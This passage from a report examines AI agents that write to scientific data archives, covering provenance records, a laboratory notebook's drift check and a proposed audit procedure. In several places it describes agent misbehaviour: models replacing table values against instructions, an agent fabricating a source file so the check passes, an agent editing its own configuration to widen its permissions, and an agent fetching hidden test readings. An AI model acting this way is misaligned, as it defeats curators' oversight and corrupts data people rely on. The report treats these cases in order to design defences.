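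Yang and colleagues then told the models to trust the table over their own knowledge. GPT-6.1-Sol changed none of the 57 directors to the real one, but GLM-5.3 still changed 10, DeepSeek 12 and Qwen3.8-Max 23. The two larger Qwen2.5 models put in the real director for more than 60 per cent of the films they knew. The models rarely changed cities in this way, even under the ordinary instructions, so the tendency depends on the kind of fact.

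Kubrick's name should be removed from a film database, so the models' first response was helpful in that setting. An observation archive needs what an instrument or a person registered on one occasion, but a model's training can supply only what people have generally written about the subject. A model trained on everything published before 1984 would have learned that 170 units was far too low for Antarctic ozone. If it had changed the satellite's readings to match, the archive would have seemed to confirm the old belief, much as AI retouching made an oriole look like a more familiar bird.

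A remembered value also has no source a curator can check, but it can be a good reason to flag a cell and look for outside evidence. In Rayyan, a public table of medical articles, one journal's identification number had become "Mar-22". DeepSeek changed it to 0003-3022, which matches the entry for an article of the same title in PubMed, the American index of medical papers. The PubMed entry justifies the correction and would be the source to record.

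DeepSeek got no credit for this repair because the supposedly correct version of the table had "22-Mar". Spreadsheet conversions appear to have damaged that version throughout, changing the date 1/1/13 to 1/13/01 and the page range 70-6 to Jun-70. TabClean, a system in which a language model writes the cleaning program, earned credit for 461 repairs to this table, and 434 of them reproduced the faulty date conversion. Yang and colleagues matched 44 of the altered dates to PubMed entries. The version labelled dirty had the right year for 42 of them, compared with one for the version labelled clean.

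## A laboratory notebook that traces agent-written numbers to their source files

When an agent stores a number, its software can also record which file the number came from, and another program can later reread the file to check the number. Oleksiy Penkov and Boyang Shen describe a notebook that works this way in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (October 2026).

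The notebook, APS ELN, serves a materials laboratory that makes and tests thin coatings. Its entries form a tree, with the process that made a sample at the top, the sample below it, and the sample's measurements below that, each with its files and numbers attached. People write to the notebook through desktop and web programs, and agents do so through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software.

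The notebook's log recorded 7,710 writes in seven months. Language-model clients made 2,043 of them (26 per cent), including 269 in a single import of older results. Within a working session, the median time between writes was 1 second on one of the models' two accounts and 2 seconds on the other, compared with 9 to 23 seconds for the six most active people. Anyone checking an agent's entries as they arrived would soon fall behind.

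### Eight studies traced to their files

Before changing the notebook's design, Penkov and Shen traced eight studies, six recorded by people and two by agents, from the sample to the stored numbers. The notebook has small programs called readers, which extract numbers from instrument files. Penkov and Shen ran the readers on the attached files and compared the results with what people had typed.

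| Studies recorded by people | Stored values | Matched the file | Differed from the file | No value to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coatings, etching and friction | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| X-ray optics | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The nine values in the last column may well be correct. Some, for example, were film thicknesses, and the reader for the instrument that measured them returned only the total range of heights on the surface.

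The four that differed may not all be mistakes either. In one study, a researcher had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the reader got 8.97 from the attached file. The instrument measures hardness by pressing a tip into the coating at several points, so the researcher may have averaged a different set of points. Someone may also have replaced the file, or a newer version of the reader may have calculated the hardness differently. Nobody could tell from the notebook which explanation was right, because it stored neither the points nor the reader's version, and 62 per cent of its files had no fingerprint that would reveal a change.

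Other entries were plainly wrong. One coating was recorded as 319.4 metres thick, presumably because someone had chosen the wrong unit. Another entry had two different pairs of hardness and stiffness values, with nothing to indicate which pair was current.

### Agents that cited their sources in prose

The agents had been more careful about sources. For every result they reported, they wrote the name of the source file, the job number and the identifier of the accepted analysis in the entry's text. Penkov and Shen spot-checked several of these results, and all matched the files.

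But the agents had not entered any results in the results table. One study had only 14 input settings there, and the other had 79 entries and 397 attached files but no values in the table. A person could still find each result and its source by reading the text, but a program searching the table for layer thicknesses would find nothing.

These records suggest that agents are not always more careless than people. People typed numbers without a source, partly because the table had no field for one, and the agents gave sources even though they could not link them. The comparison is small, and it is uneven because Penkov and Shen checked all 26 of the people's values but only a few of the agents'. These agents also had real files to work from, unlike the agents in the earlier tests that invented readings for an empty file.

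One of the two agents also had little opportunity to tamper with the evidence. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes how this agent controlled a machine that deposits alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. It could read and write only its own project, so it could not alter the calibration record or the measurements that determined whether its mirrors had passed.

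### What the new design stores with each number

Penkov and Shen changed the database so that it can store a source record for every number. The record's first field gives the kind of source: "Reader" if a reader extracted the number from a file, "Derived" if the server calculated it from other stored numbers, and "Manual" if a user typed it. Numbers without a source record are "Unknown".

A Reader value has four more fields: the source file, the reader, the reader's version, and the name of the quantity in the file. The file must be attached to the same entry as the number, or to one above or below it in the tree, so an agent can't cite a file from an unrelated sample. If someone edits the number, the notebook changes its source to Manual and keeps a note of the original reader.

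Some measurements depend on which part of the data a researcher chooses, as well as on the source file. To find a coating's thickness, for instance, a researcher can map the surface where the coating ends, mark one rectangle on the coating and another on the bare material, and calculate the difference in height between them. The notebook now stores the coordinates of both rectangles. It also stores which points went into a hardness value and which part of a friction test went into an average.

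For a Derived value, the server does the arithmetic, so an agent cannot submit its own answer. One such value is the wear rate, which measures how quickly a sliding ball or tip grinds a coating away:

K = A / (2FN).

The wear rate is the volume removed divided by the product of the force and the total sliding distance. The groove's length appears in both the volume and the distance, so it cancels, leaving A / (2FN), where A is the cross-sectional area of the worn groove, F is the force on the coating, and N is the number of back-and-forth cycles. In one trial, the three measured areas were 0.00620, 0.00553 and 0.00621 mm², which average 0.00598 mm². The force was 9.81 newtons and there were 1,000 cycles, so the wear rate was 0.00598 / (2 × 9.81 × 1,000), or 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimetre. The notebook stores the formula's version, links to all five inputs (the three areas, the force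 and the number of cycles), and the value each input had at the time of the calculation.

The notebook also computes a content hash for each uploaded file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that in practice changes if even one character does. APS ELN uses the MD5 method, which is adequate for detecting accidental damage. To detect deliberate tampering, an archive would need a stronger method, such as the SHA-256 hash in *K-Dense BYOK*.

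Administrators can set plausible limits for each type of quantity. The notebook rejects an agent's value outside those limits unless the agent explicitly overrides the check. It also accepts a number with no source and marks it Unknown. A public archive could be stricter about both overrides and missing sources.

### How the drift check works

The drift check recomputes each stored Reader value by running the current reader on the stored file with the saved rectangles or other selection. It flags the value if the result, the reader or its version has changed, or if the file is missing or unreadable. The check never changes the notebook.

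For values that depend on a selection, the check also reports whether the file's hash has changed and whether someone has since saved a different default selection for that file. If the laboratory had imported the hardness of 14.1 gigapascals this way, the check could have distinguished between the possible explanations for the discrepancy.

To check a Derived value, the software first compares each input with its source, then repeats the calculation with the current inputs. If someone changed the smallest groove area from 0.00553 to 0.00653 mm², the recalculated wear rate would be 3.22 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 3.05 × 10⁻⁷, and the software would flag both the changed input and the changed result.

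The check would probably catch an agent that cited a real file for an invented number, because rereading the file would give a different value. It could miss a real number that the agent had mislabeled. For example, if the agent stored the thickness of the carbon layers as that of the cobalt layers, but correctly recorded which quantity it had read, rereading that quantity would give the same number and the value would pass. The check cannot test Manual and Unknown values because they have no file to reread.

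### Two trial studies and their limits

Penkov and Shen tried the new design in two studies, one on an X-ray mirror and one on a wear-resistant coating. Agents recorded both studies from written instructions that required every value to come from a reader or a server formula. The agents stored 46 values, 45 from readers and one from the wear-rate formula, and the drift check found no changes.

That result is weak evidence by itself, since the check had run the same readers on the same files. A better test came from a separate script that recalculated the numbers from the raw files without the readers. It closely reproduced 44 of the 46. The other two, a friction coefficient and an automatically measured step height, differed by up to 4 and 10 per cent respectively, because the script used simpler rules to decide which data to include. Neither study included planted errors, so the trials do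 not show how many real mistakes the check would catch in months of ordinary use.

All the evidence comes from one laboratory. Penkov designed the notebook and owns the company that develops it. For the audit, a language-model agent matched stored values to files and computed the statistics, although Penkov verified every row of the comparison. Penkov and Shen disclose all of this and have published the data and scripts on Zenodo, so others can check the counts.

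They also checked the documentation and source code of five other notebooks and research-data platforms for similar features. None links an individual number to both the file it came from and the version of the program that extracted it. NOMAD, a platform for materials data, comes closest, but it records this information only for a whole upload.

APS ELN overwrites old values. Its log records that an agent changed a number and when, but not the earlier value. If an agent mistakenly changed a valid reading of 174 to 300, a curator could see from the log that the reading had changed but could restore the 174 only if it was still in a file. Two of the other platforms, Chemotion and openBIS, keep earlier values.

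*K-Dense BYOK* describes a different kind of log, where entries can be added but never changed. The software writes the log by monitoring the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to it.

Watching has limits too, because when an agent runs a program, the software can only compare the project folder before and after to see which files changed. It labels a link between a step and a file "observed" if the link is certain, "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have caused the change, and "declared" if only the agent reported it. The log traces whole files, whereas APS ELN traces single numbers. The log also does not yet record the versions of the software that the agent's programs used.

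### General standards for recording who did what

APS ELN's source record has its own format, so another archive's software would need a translation to read it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for such records in *PROV-DM* (2013). The vocabulary has the same three main parts as the astronomers' model in IVOA (2019): entities, activities and agents.

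Two of its other terms are useful for AI agents. A "plan" is the set of steps an agent meant to follow, such as a file of instructions. "Delegation" means that one agent acts on behalf of another, and the other keeps some of the responsibility. A record can therefore name both the language model that wrote a number and the researcher who delegated the task to it.

The standard also warns that an input to a process is not necessarily a source of its output. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, an agent may open ten station files and use only one, but a log of opened files would list all ten.

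*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to language-model agents. It adds records of each tool call and model call, along with the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. After each layer, a physics program scores the options for the next one, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences later ones.

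A user can trace a bad choice back to the prompt and the sensor data, or forward to every later layer it affected. Tracing forward would be especially useful in an archive. In the earlier example of the invented proteins, a curator who corrected protein B could have listed the 110 labels that software had copied from it. But Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on an imitation of the printing process, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how many errors the searches helped people find.

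PROV-AGENT needs changes to the agent's software before a run. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs the links afterwards from ordinary logs. This could help with finished work, although it cannot recover a step that nobody logged.

Several 2026 proposals also record the claims agents base on data. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose giving each claim its own identifier and a link to the exact value behind it. In one of their examples, an agent's draft reports a score of 87.4, but the linked table has 84.7. A checking program marks the claim as failed, and the failure stays in the log even after someone corrects the draft. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) builds on a format that also states what would disprove each claim and uses tags to separate human input, a model's suggestions and work that a program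 actually carried out.

In *Symposium*, Pratt (2026) proposes a shared record for communities of agents. Nobody can alter a published item, so a correction is a new item that names the one it replaces and gives the reason. Agents can cite anything down to a single table cell, but they can cite it as evidence only if its publisher has declared it usable as evidence. A version of this rule could prevent an agent from treating a placeholder or gap-filled value as a measurement, if the publisher labelled it honestly.

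*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) links each review to one version of a file, so if the file changes after someone has checked it, the new version does not inherit the approval. In its test, the exported records kept an unreviewed revision separate from the reviewed one. But an ordinary folder with thorough documentation also contained the evidence for all seven of the test's questions. Thorough documentation may therefore achieve much of what a special format does, at least for a person with time to read the folder.

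Few developers publish such records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of them, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

### A complete record for one value

In the coating trial, an agent stored a step height of 358 nanometres, measured with the notebook's standard rectangles. The table combines APS ELN's source record with fields from other systems. All details except the height, sample number and rectangles are invented.

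| Field | Entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 358 nm, height of the coating's edge on sample 261015A | APS ELN |
| Kind of source | Reader | APS ELN |
| Source file | File 17, a height map from an optical profilometer | APS ELN |
| Content hash | 9b1f4c07e2a85d36c0f7a1e44d8b2593 | APS ELN |
| Reader and version | Profilometry reader, version 2.3 | APS ELN |
| Quantity in the file | Step height | APS ELN |
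| Selection | Pixels 69–208 and 347–486 across, both 80–403 down, on a map of 556 × 484 | APS ELN |
| Method of calculation | Step-height algorithm, version 1 | APS ELN |
| Time and account | 15 October 2026, 14:02:11, agent account | APS ELN's log |
| Model and settings | Model name, version and temperature setting | PROV-AGENT |
| Prompt and response | Links to the saved text of both | PROV-AGENT |
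| Instructions | Recording instructions, version 4 | W3C PROV |
| Acting on behalf of | The researcher in charge of the study | W3C PROV |
| Earlier values | None | Chemotion and openBIS |

With this record, another researcher could obtain file 17, confirm its hash, apply the same reader to the same rectangles and get 358 again. If researchers later found that the model often chose poor rectangles, a curator could search for every value it had written.

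The record for a Derived value would contain the formula, its version and links to its inputs instead of the file, reader and selection. An estimate for a missing temperature could have the same kind of record, listing the neighbouring stations and the formula that combined their readings. The estimate would still need a quality flag.

Storing all this for every number in a large archive would take far more space than the numbers. But if an agent fills 10,000 gaps with one program, the archive can store the program, model and instructions once and link each value to them. Yin and colleagues suggest a similar approach, with identifiers and hashes for most items and fuller records for selected claims.

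### A traceable number can still be wrong

Provenance shows how someone obtained a number, but the number may still be wrong. When Penkov and Shen placed the rectangles elsewhere on the coating maps, they got step heights from 230 to 770 nanometres. An agent could have stored any of these with a complete source record, and the drift check would have reproduced each one exactly. Only someone who understood the measurement could judge which rectangles were suitable.

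An agent could also fabricate the source file by filling it with random numbers, then upload it and extract a value with an approved reader. The hash would match and the drift check would pass, because both start from the uploaded file. To prevent this, the instrument or its control software would have to deposit the raw file directly where the agent could read it but not change it.

A log can also accurately record a bad reason for a change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced an agent's output from what supports it. Suppose an agent finds an old note saying that a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and lowers a month of temperatures to correct for it. The log correctly gives the note as the cause of the change, but the note does not support the correction if it was about a different thermometer. They also found that few of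 the systems they surveyed reported any protection against someone altering the log.

The same problem can affect a laboratory's main conclusions. A 2023 paper in *Nature* described an autonomous laboratory that made inorganic compounds. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later addressed concerns about whether the X-ray diffraction data had clearly identified the compounds and whether the materials were new. A perfect link from each compound to its diffraction file could have helped critics find out whether the trouble lay in the measurement, the analysis of the pattern, or the rule for calling a material new, but it would not have settled either question.

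## How a curator could audit an agent's contributions

A complete source record shows where an agent's number came from, but a curator still has to decide whether to accept it. An audit for that purpose could have six steps. The full procedure is a proposal, but laboratories, weather services and border inspectors already use many of its parts, mostly for work without AI.

| Step | Already in use | Proposed for agents |
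|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | Staging and append-only tables at a physics laboratory | Separate levels of permission for agents |
| 2. Automatic checks | Limits, repeats and neighbour tests on weather data | A test for values that vary too little |
| 3. Sampling | Inspection of imported plants | A sample from each batch and model version |
| 4. Planted errors | Tests of gravitational-wave searches | Measuring how many of an agent's errors reviewers catch |
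| 5. Hidden readings | Tests of gap-filling networks | Tests of agents and their stated uncertainty |
| 6. Withdrawal | Recovering earlier calibrations from a stored history | Reversing everything that one agent version wrote |

In an invented example, an agent submits 20,000 daily maximum temperatures to a climate archive. It has cleaned 10,000 readings and filled 10,000 gaps. The developer updated the agent's model halfway through each task, so there are four batches of 5,000 values, one for each combination of task and model version.

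### Step 1: Access

The agent gets its own account, so that the archive's log separates the agent's entries from those of the researcher who runs it. The account can read the original measurements but can write only to a staging area.

Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), in *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data*, propose permissions for agents that work with data from GlueX, a nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. They sort agents' tasks into five classes, according to the consequences. Applied to the temperature archive, the classes would look like this:

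| Class | What the agent could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and discovery | Look up readings, flags and documents | It changes nothing |
| Proposal | Submit a corrected temperature | Nobody can alter the proposal afterwards, and submitting it does not approve it |
| Execution request | Ask the archive to run a gap-filling program | Only registered programs, with listed inputs and bounded settings |
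| Approval support | Summarise failed checks for the curator | It cannot approve a record or waive a failed check |
| High-impact action | Publish or delete records, or change who has access | Normally closed to agents acting alone |

Panta and colleagues want ordinary program code, never the language model, to check who is making a request and what they may do. Each write would need a short-lived credential that names both the agent and the person it works for. A person would have to approve the exact proposal for any consequential change. Nobody could confirm 20,000 temperatures one by one, so the curator in the example would approve a whole batch. Any later change to the batch would cancel the approval.

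Two GlueX databases already have features that an archive could copy, though GlueX has not adopted these classes. In one, each account has its own rights, the public has a read-only copy, and occasional manual corrections go through a staging area. The other holds calibration constants, and a new constant never overwrites an old one.

Some research software already restricts agents. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help run scientific computing jobs. They can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but need confirmation to write elsewhere in the user's home directory. Without this restriction, an agent could edit its own configuration file to give itself more permissions. Letting agents edit data without asking is reasonable when a researcher works on copies, but an archive's restrictions have to protect the data themselves.

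### Step 2: Automatic checks

Software first tries to reproduce the agent's values by rerunning its cleaning program on the original readings and comparing the results. It also checks any copied value against its source file, as the drift check in the laboratory notebook does. If the agent typed its estimates straight into the file instead of using a program, there is nothing to rerun, and the curator should send them back. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that agents call validated analysis software instead of doing the numerical work themselves, and that the software return plots, parameter tables and provenance records for experts to inspect.

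The next checks look for impossible and repeated values. NOAA applies 19 automatic tests to its daily station data, which Durre, Menne and colleagues (2010) describe in *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations*. The tests flag temperatures below −89.4 °C or above 57.7 °C, the world records at the time. They also flag 20 or more identical temperatures in a row, and any month that exactly repeats another month of the same year or the same month of another year. If an agent filled a missing July by copying the previous year's July, the last test would flag the copied data.

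NOAA's tests check for duplicates, outliers and inconsistencies, so a curator would have to add one for values that vary too little, because estimates usually vary less than real readings. Suppose the values that the agent labelled as readings at one station have a standard deviation of 3.1 °C over five Julys, compared with 4.0 °C for a similar number of undisputed July readings. The ratio of the variances is 3.1² / 4.0², or 0.60. With about 150 independent values in each group, chance alone would seldom push the ratio below 0.73, so some of the "readings" may be estimates. The real limit should be somewhat lower, because temperatures on consecutive days are similar and so aren't independent. Properly flagged estimates would often fail this test too, but that wouldn't suggest misconduct.

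A value that fails a check should go to a person for review, because it may be real. Durre, Menne and Vose (2008), in *Strategies for Evaluating Quality Assurance Procedures*, note that one ocean archive's software rejected many of the unusually warm readings from the 1982–83 El Niño because its limits were too tight. NOAA's staff set their limits by examining random samples of flagged values, using scans of the observers' paper forms where available. They did not accept a test if more than one in five of the values it flagged turned out to be valid. The combined system flags 0.24 per cent of NOAA's values, and 1 to 2 per cent of those flags are false alarms.

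### Step 3: Sampling

Suppose that all 20,000 values pass the automatic checks. A curator now has to decide how many of them a person should examine.

Let p be the share of bad records and s the chance that a reviewer who looks at a bad record notices the problem. A record drawn at random is both bad and noticed with probability ps, so the reviewer passes it with probability 1 − ps. The chance of passing n records in a row is (1 − ps)ⁿ. If the curator accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding nothing in a batch with that share of bad records, then

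(1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps).

If p = 1 per cent, a perfect reviewer (s = 1) has to examine 299 records (−2.996 / −0.01005, rounded up). A reviewer who notices only half the bad records (s = 0.5) has to examine 598.

Border inspectors use the same formula to look for pests in imported plants. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard, lists both sample sizes. For a consignment of 20,000 items, its tables give 296 and 589, slightly fewer because inspectors do not examine the same item twice.

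A simpler version, the rule of three, puts n at about 3/(ps) and is accurate enough for most purposes. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and ln(1 − ps) is almost −ps when ps is small. The same rule gives an upper limit on the share of bad records when a review finds none. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 records, the curator can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 3/300, or 1 per cent, of the submission is bad. In a submission of 20,000, that could still mean 200 bad records. If the reviewer notices only half of the bad records, the limit doubles to 2 per cent.

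The chance of finding bad records depends far more on how many records a curator checks than on their share of the submission, so checking a fixed percentage of every submission would be a mistake. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) calculates that when 10 per cent of items are infested, a 2 per cent sample would find a pest in only 19 per cent of consignments of 100 items (2 items checked), but in 99.8 per cent of consignments of 3,000 (60 items checked).

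The curator must also not keep drawing new samples from a failed batch until it passes, a practice IPPC forbids for plants. An agent can resubmit a batch with almost no effort. A batch with 1 per cent bad records has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, so it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

**Batches and model versions.** An agent's mistakes are likely to cluster, because one faulty instruction or model update can affect thousands of records. Suppose 1 per cent of version 2's gap-filled values are bad and the other three batches contain no errors. That makes 50 bad records out of 20,000, or 0.25 per cent. With s = 0.5, a random sample of 598 from the whole submission would have only a 53 per cent chance of finding one. For a 95 per cent chance, the curator needs to sample 598 records from the bad batch. Since nobody knows in advance which batch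 that is, this means sampling 598 from each of the four, or 2,392 in all.

Plant inspectors work similarly. According to *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments*, they round a sample size of 598 up to 600 and usually draw the sample within a single line of goods.

Reviewers should draw records from as many different months and stations as possible, even though it may be easier to check a whole month while its paper form is open. Suppose the agent ruined 1 per cent of the station-months completely and left the others intact. A reviewer who read 20 whole months, or about 600 records, would have at most an 18 per cent chance of finding a ruined month (1 − 0.99²⁰), because the sample contains only 20 independent choices.

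If the reviewer finds a bad record, its provenance may reveal the cause, such as a faulty line in the agent's program. The curator can then search the batch for other records with the same cause and return the batch for correction. It also makes sense to check records where errors seem likely, such as those the agent changed most. These extra records should not count towards the 598, because they are not a random sample.

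### Step 4: Planted errors

The value s = 0.5 is still a guess. To measure s, a colleague of the reviewer plants known errors among the sampled records, and the curator counts how many the reviewer finds. The iNaturalist user who suggested uploading generated pictures from test accounts proposed the same method.

Suppose the colleague plants 60 errors, 20 of each of three kinds. The reviewer finds 19 of the readings with swapped digits, 10 of the readings copied from the following day, and 1 of the estimates labelled as readings. That is 30 out of 60, so s = 0.5 on average. But with so few planted errors, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.63. *Instructions for the Animal Sample Size Table*, from APHIS, the American agency that monitors animal disease, recommends using the lower end of such a range, which raises the sample from 598 to 809 per batch. Green (2025),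 in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, treats the uncertainty mathematically and also warns that samples may be too small if people assume they know a test's sensitivity exactly.

For estimates labelled as readings, s is only 0.05, below the average, and the formula gives a sample of 5,990 records, more than a batch contains. Even a reviewer who examined all 5,000 records in a batch with 50 of these estimates would have an 8 per cent chance of noticing none (0.95⁵⁰). Rather than have people review more records, a curator can use software to look for each value in the station's raw file, where an estimate would have no matching reading.

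Planted errors measure s accurately only if they resemble the agent's real ones. Durre and colleagues raise this problem with earlier tests of error-checking software, in which meteorologists added errors to weather data without knowing whether the software missed real errors at the same rate. A curator can reduce the problem by planting copies of mistakes that people have caught in the agent's earlier work.

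Planted errors can also contaminate the archive they are meant to protect. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, tests its searches by moving the detector's mirrors to imitate a signal. In some tests, only a small team knows the signal is fake. Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!* describes a 2010 test that covered people's judgement as well as the software. The scientists had approved a paper announcing a discovery before their managers revealed that the signal was planted.

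An older fake stayed in the public data without a label. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) searched LIGO's early recordings with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce a candidate this strong about once in a billion years. The public list of planted signals had no entry within four hours of it. Fong and colleagues discovered that the signal was fake only by consulting internal recordings of the mirror controls, which outsiders cannot download. The fake, which did not involve an AI agent, had gone unreported for 18 years.

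The archive added the signal to its list in January 2026, and in February it added another signal from the same day, according to the revision history in GWOSC's *S5 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*. Iosif (2026) still calls the list "best-effort" in *Additional blind hardware injections in S5*.

For the temperature archive, the safest arrangement is to plant errors only in a copy that the reviewers see. The colleague writes the list of planted records before making the copy and gives it to a second person. Before publication, software compares the release file with the version in the staging area and blocks the release if any value differs without an approved reason. The reviewers should not have access to the staging area during the test, because they could find the planted errors by comparing their copy with the staged version. LIGO's blind tests had that weakness. A LIGO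 technical document describes them as blind "only by convention", since any member could look up the evidence.

Observatories already use simpler safeguards. GWOSC's *O3 Hardware Injections* explains that LIGO marks the times of planted signals in its data files, while its European partner Virgo removed its own from the main data channel.

### Step 5: Hidden readings

The agent's estimates need a separate test, because a reviewer cannot tell whether 20.7 °C is a good guess for a day without a reading. The curator hides some real readings, asks the agent to fill the gaps, and compares its answers with the real values. Researchers already test gap-filling networks this way. But an agent could download the hidden readings from a public copy of the archive, so the curator should either use unpublished readings or cut off the agent's access to other copies.

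The gaps should also resemble real ones. Instruments often fail for weeks at a time or during storms, and estimating a month in a remote valley is much harder than estimating one calm day between two readings. Some stations should have too little information for any useful estimate, so that the curator can see whether the agent leaves the gap empty.

Suppose the curator hides 400 readings, and the agent gives each estimate a standard uncertainty of 1.0 °C. The average error is only 0.1 °C because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but the errors have a standard deviation of 2.0 °C. About 269 readings lie within 1.96 °C of their estimates, whereas about 380 would if the stated uncertainty were right and the errors followed a normal distribution.

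When the estimates are combined with other data, a common method weights each value by one over the square of its uncertainty. Because the stated uncertainty is half what it should be, these estimates would get four times the weight they should. The curator could still accept them if the agent's developer doubled the stated uncertainty and a new set of hidden readings confirmed the correction.

The curator should look at the hottest and coldest hidden days separately, because filling gaps with single best estimates removes extremes even when the average error is small.

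A similar test works for cleaning. The curator includes 100 extreme readings that paper forms or nearby instruments have confirmed, and counts how many the agent changes. If it changes none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the share of such readings it would change. That would still be a high rate of damage in an archive that people use to study extremes.

All these results apply only to the model version and instructions tested, so the curator should test again after each update. Agents can also behave differently from one run to the next, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so the curator should run each test several times.

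### Step 6: Withdrawal

Some errors will survive the first five steps. Six months after the release, for example, a curator might discover that version 2 moved readings to the wrong day at stations where the observer reads the thermometer in the morning. This would be an easy mistake to make because, as Durre and colleagues explain, weather services differ over whether such a reading belongs to the day it was taken or the day before. NOAA's neighbour tests allow for this by accepting a match with the previous or following day, so they could easily pass a reading that an agent had moved by one day.

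The curator first suspends the agent's account, then searches for everything that version 2 wrote. The search returns 10,000 records, most of which may be correct. The curator can still reasonably withdraw all of them at once, because the archive kept the originals and can reinstate the good records after checking them. Software restores the earlier reading wherever version 2 cleaned a value and puts −9999 back wherever it filled a gap. The curator has to decide individually what to do with any records that a person has edited since then.

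The withdrawal should add entries to the history without erasing the old ones, so that someone who used the faulty values can see what they were. GlueX's calibration database already works this way, and users can recover any past state by choosing a date. The archive can hide the withdrawn values from ordinary searches while staff keep access to them, as eBird does with its "Artificial" tag.

Finding the derived products is harder. Version 2's errors may have entered monthly averages, gridded maps and even corrections at stations the agent never worked on. When Panta and colleagues assessed GlueX, its data files had no permanent identifiers, and its records of conditions and calibrations were not linked to the files they described. Jefferson Lab has since put a catalogue into service and built a prototype that registers files, with their provenance, as the detector produces them. An archive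 needs similar provenance links to list every product made from a withdrawn temperature.

The archive can then notify the maintainers of those products and publish the affected record numbers, the dates and the reason. It cannot contact everyone who downloaded a file anonymously. Kuznetsov and colleagues want journals to require a machine-readable record of any analysis an agent runs, including the identifiers and versions of its data. With such records, software could search published papers for the faulty release.

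Before the first release, a curator could test the withdrawal process by asking a colleague to find and reverse one batch of the agent's contributions in the staging area. If the search misses records there, it will miss them in the public archive too.

### Reviewer hours and the shortage of staff

Durre and colleagues found that a person needed about five minutes on average to inspect one station value, though the time varied greatly with the number of sources consulted. At that rate, the sampling in the example would take this long:

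| Sampling plan, for p = 1 per cent | Records examined | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from the whole submission, perfect reviewer | 299 | 25 |
| One sample from the whole submission, s = 0.5 | 598 | 50 |
| A sample from each of the four batches, s = 0.5 | 2,392 | 199 |
| A sample from each of the four batches, s = 0.37 | 3,236 | 270 |
| Every record | 20,000 | 1,667 |

The third plan would take one person five weeks. An agent that wrote one value a second, like those in the laboratory notebook, could produce the whole submission in under six hours. Few archives could keep up, and Durre and colleagues thought the samples needed to measure rare errors would probably be too large to check by hand. They suggested checking perhaps 100 values and considered the result inconclusive if all of them were correct. By the rule of three, that result would at least rule out an error rate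 above 3 per cent, if the reviewer made no mistakes.

The easiest way to reduce the checking is to use larger batches. A uniform batch of 100,000 records needs almost the same sample as one of 5,000, so an archive could ask agents to submit less often and to keep the same model version and instructions throughout each batch. It could also accept a weaker guarantee. Aiming to detect an error rate of 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent reduces the sample to 119 records per batch with s = 0.5, or about 40 hours of checking for all four batches. An error rate just under 5 per cent might be tolerable in a search index but not in a record of temperature extremes.

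NOAA solved its staffing problem by having experts check samples by hand while they designed the automatic tests, and the finished system runs without routine review. Dunn also considers automatic checks essential for *HadISD*, a collection of station data from around the world, because people cannot inspect thousands of records with tens of thousands of observations each. A curator could similarly audit each new agent version thoroughly and then take smaller samples. But NOAA's tests apply the same rules every time and a language model may not, so the smaller samples would have to continue for as long as the agent contributed.

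### AI reviewers that share the agent's errors

Archives could save more time by having another AI system review the records, but how much this helps depends on which errors it misses. Suppose a person and an AI reviewer each catch half of the bad records. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch three-quarters, and the sample falls from 598 records to 398. If they miss exactly the same records, the sample stays at 598. If the AI reviewer replaces the person and tends to overlook the same kinds of errors as the agent, it may approve nearly everything the agent got wrong.

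Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend using reviewers built on different model families and basing their verdicts on rerun code and test results, not on a vote alone. Rerunning the code is the more important safeguard, because models from different companies can make the same mistake. In Creanga and Dinu's study, all six models' ratings of old weather reports were too cold before 1800 and too warm afterwards. A majority vote among those models would have confirmed the false trend.

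A curator can plant errors to measure how often the AI reviewer and the human reviewer miss the same ones. Suppose each misses 30 of 60 planted errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 15 of the same errors. If they both miss 28, the second reviewer adds very little. The test should also include real mistakes by the agent that people caught, since invented errors may not reveal a weakness that the agent and the AI reviewer share.

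### Agents that nobody declares

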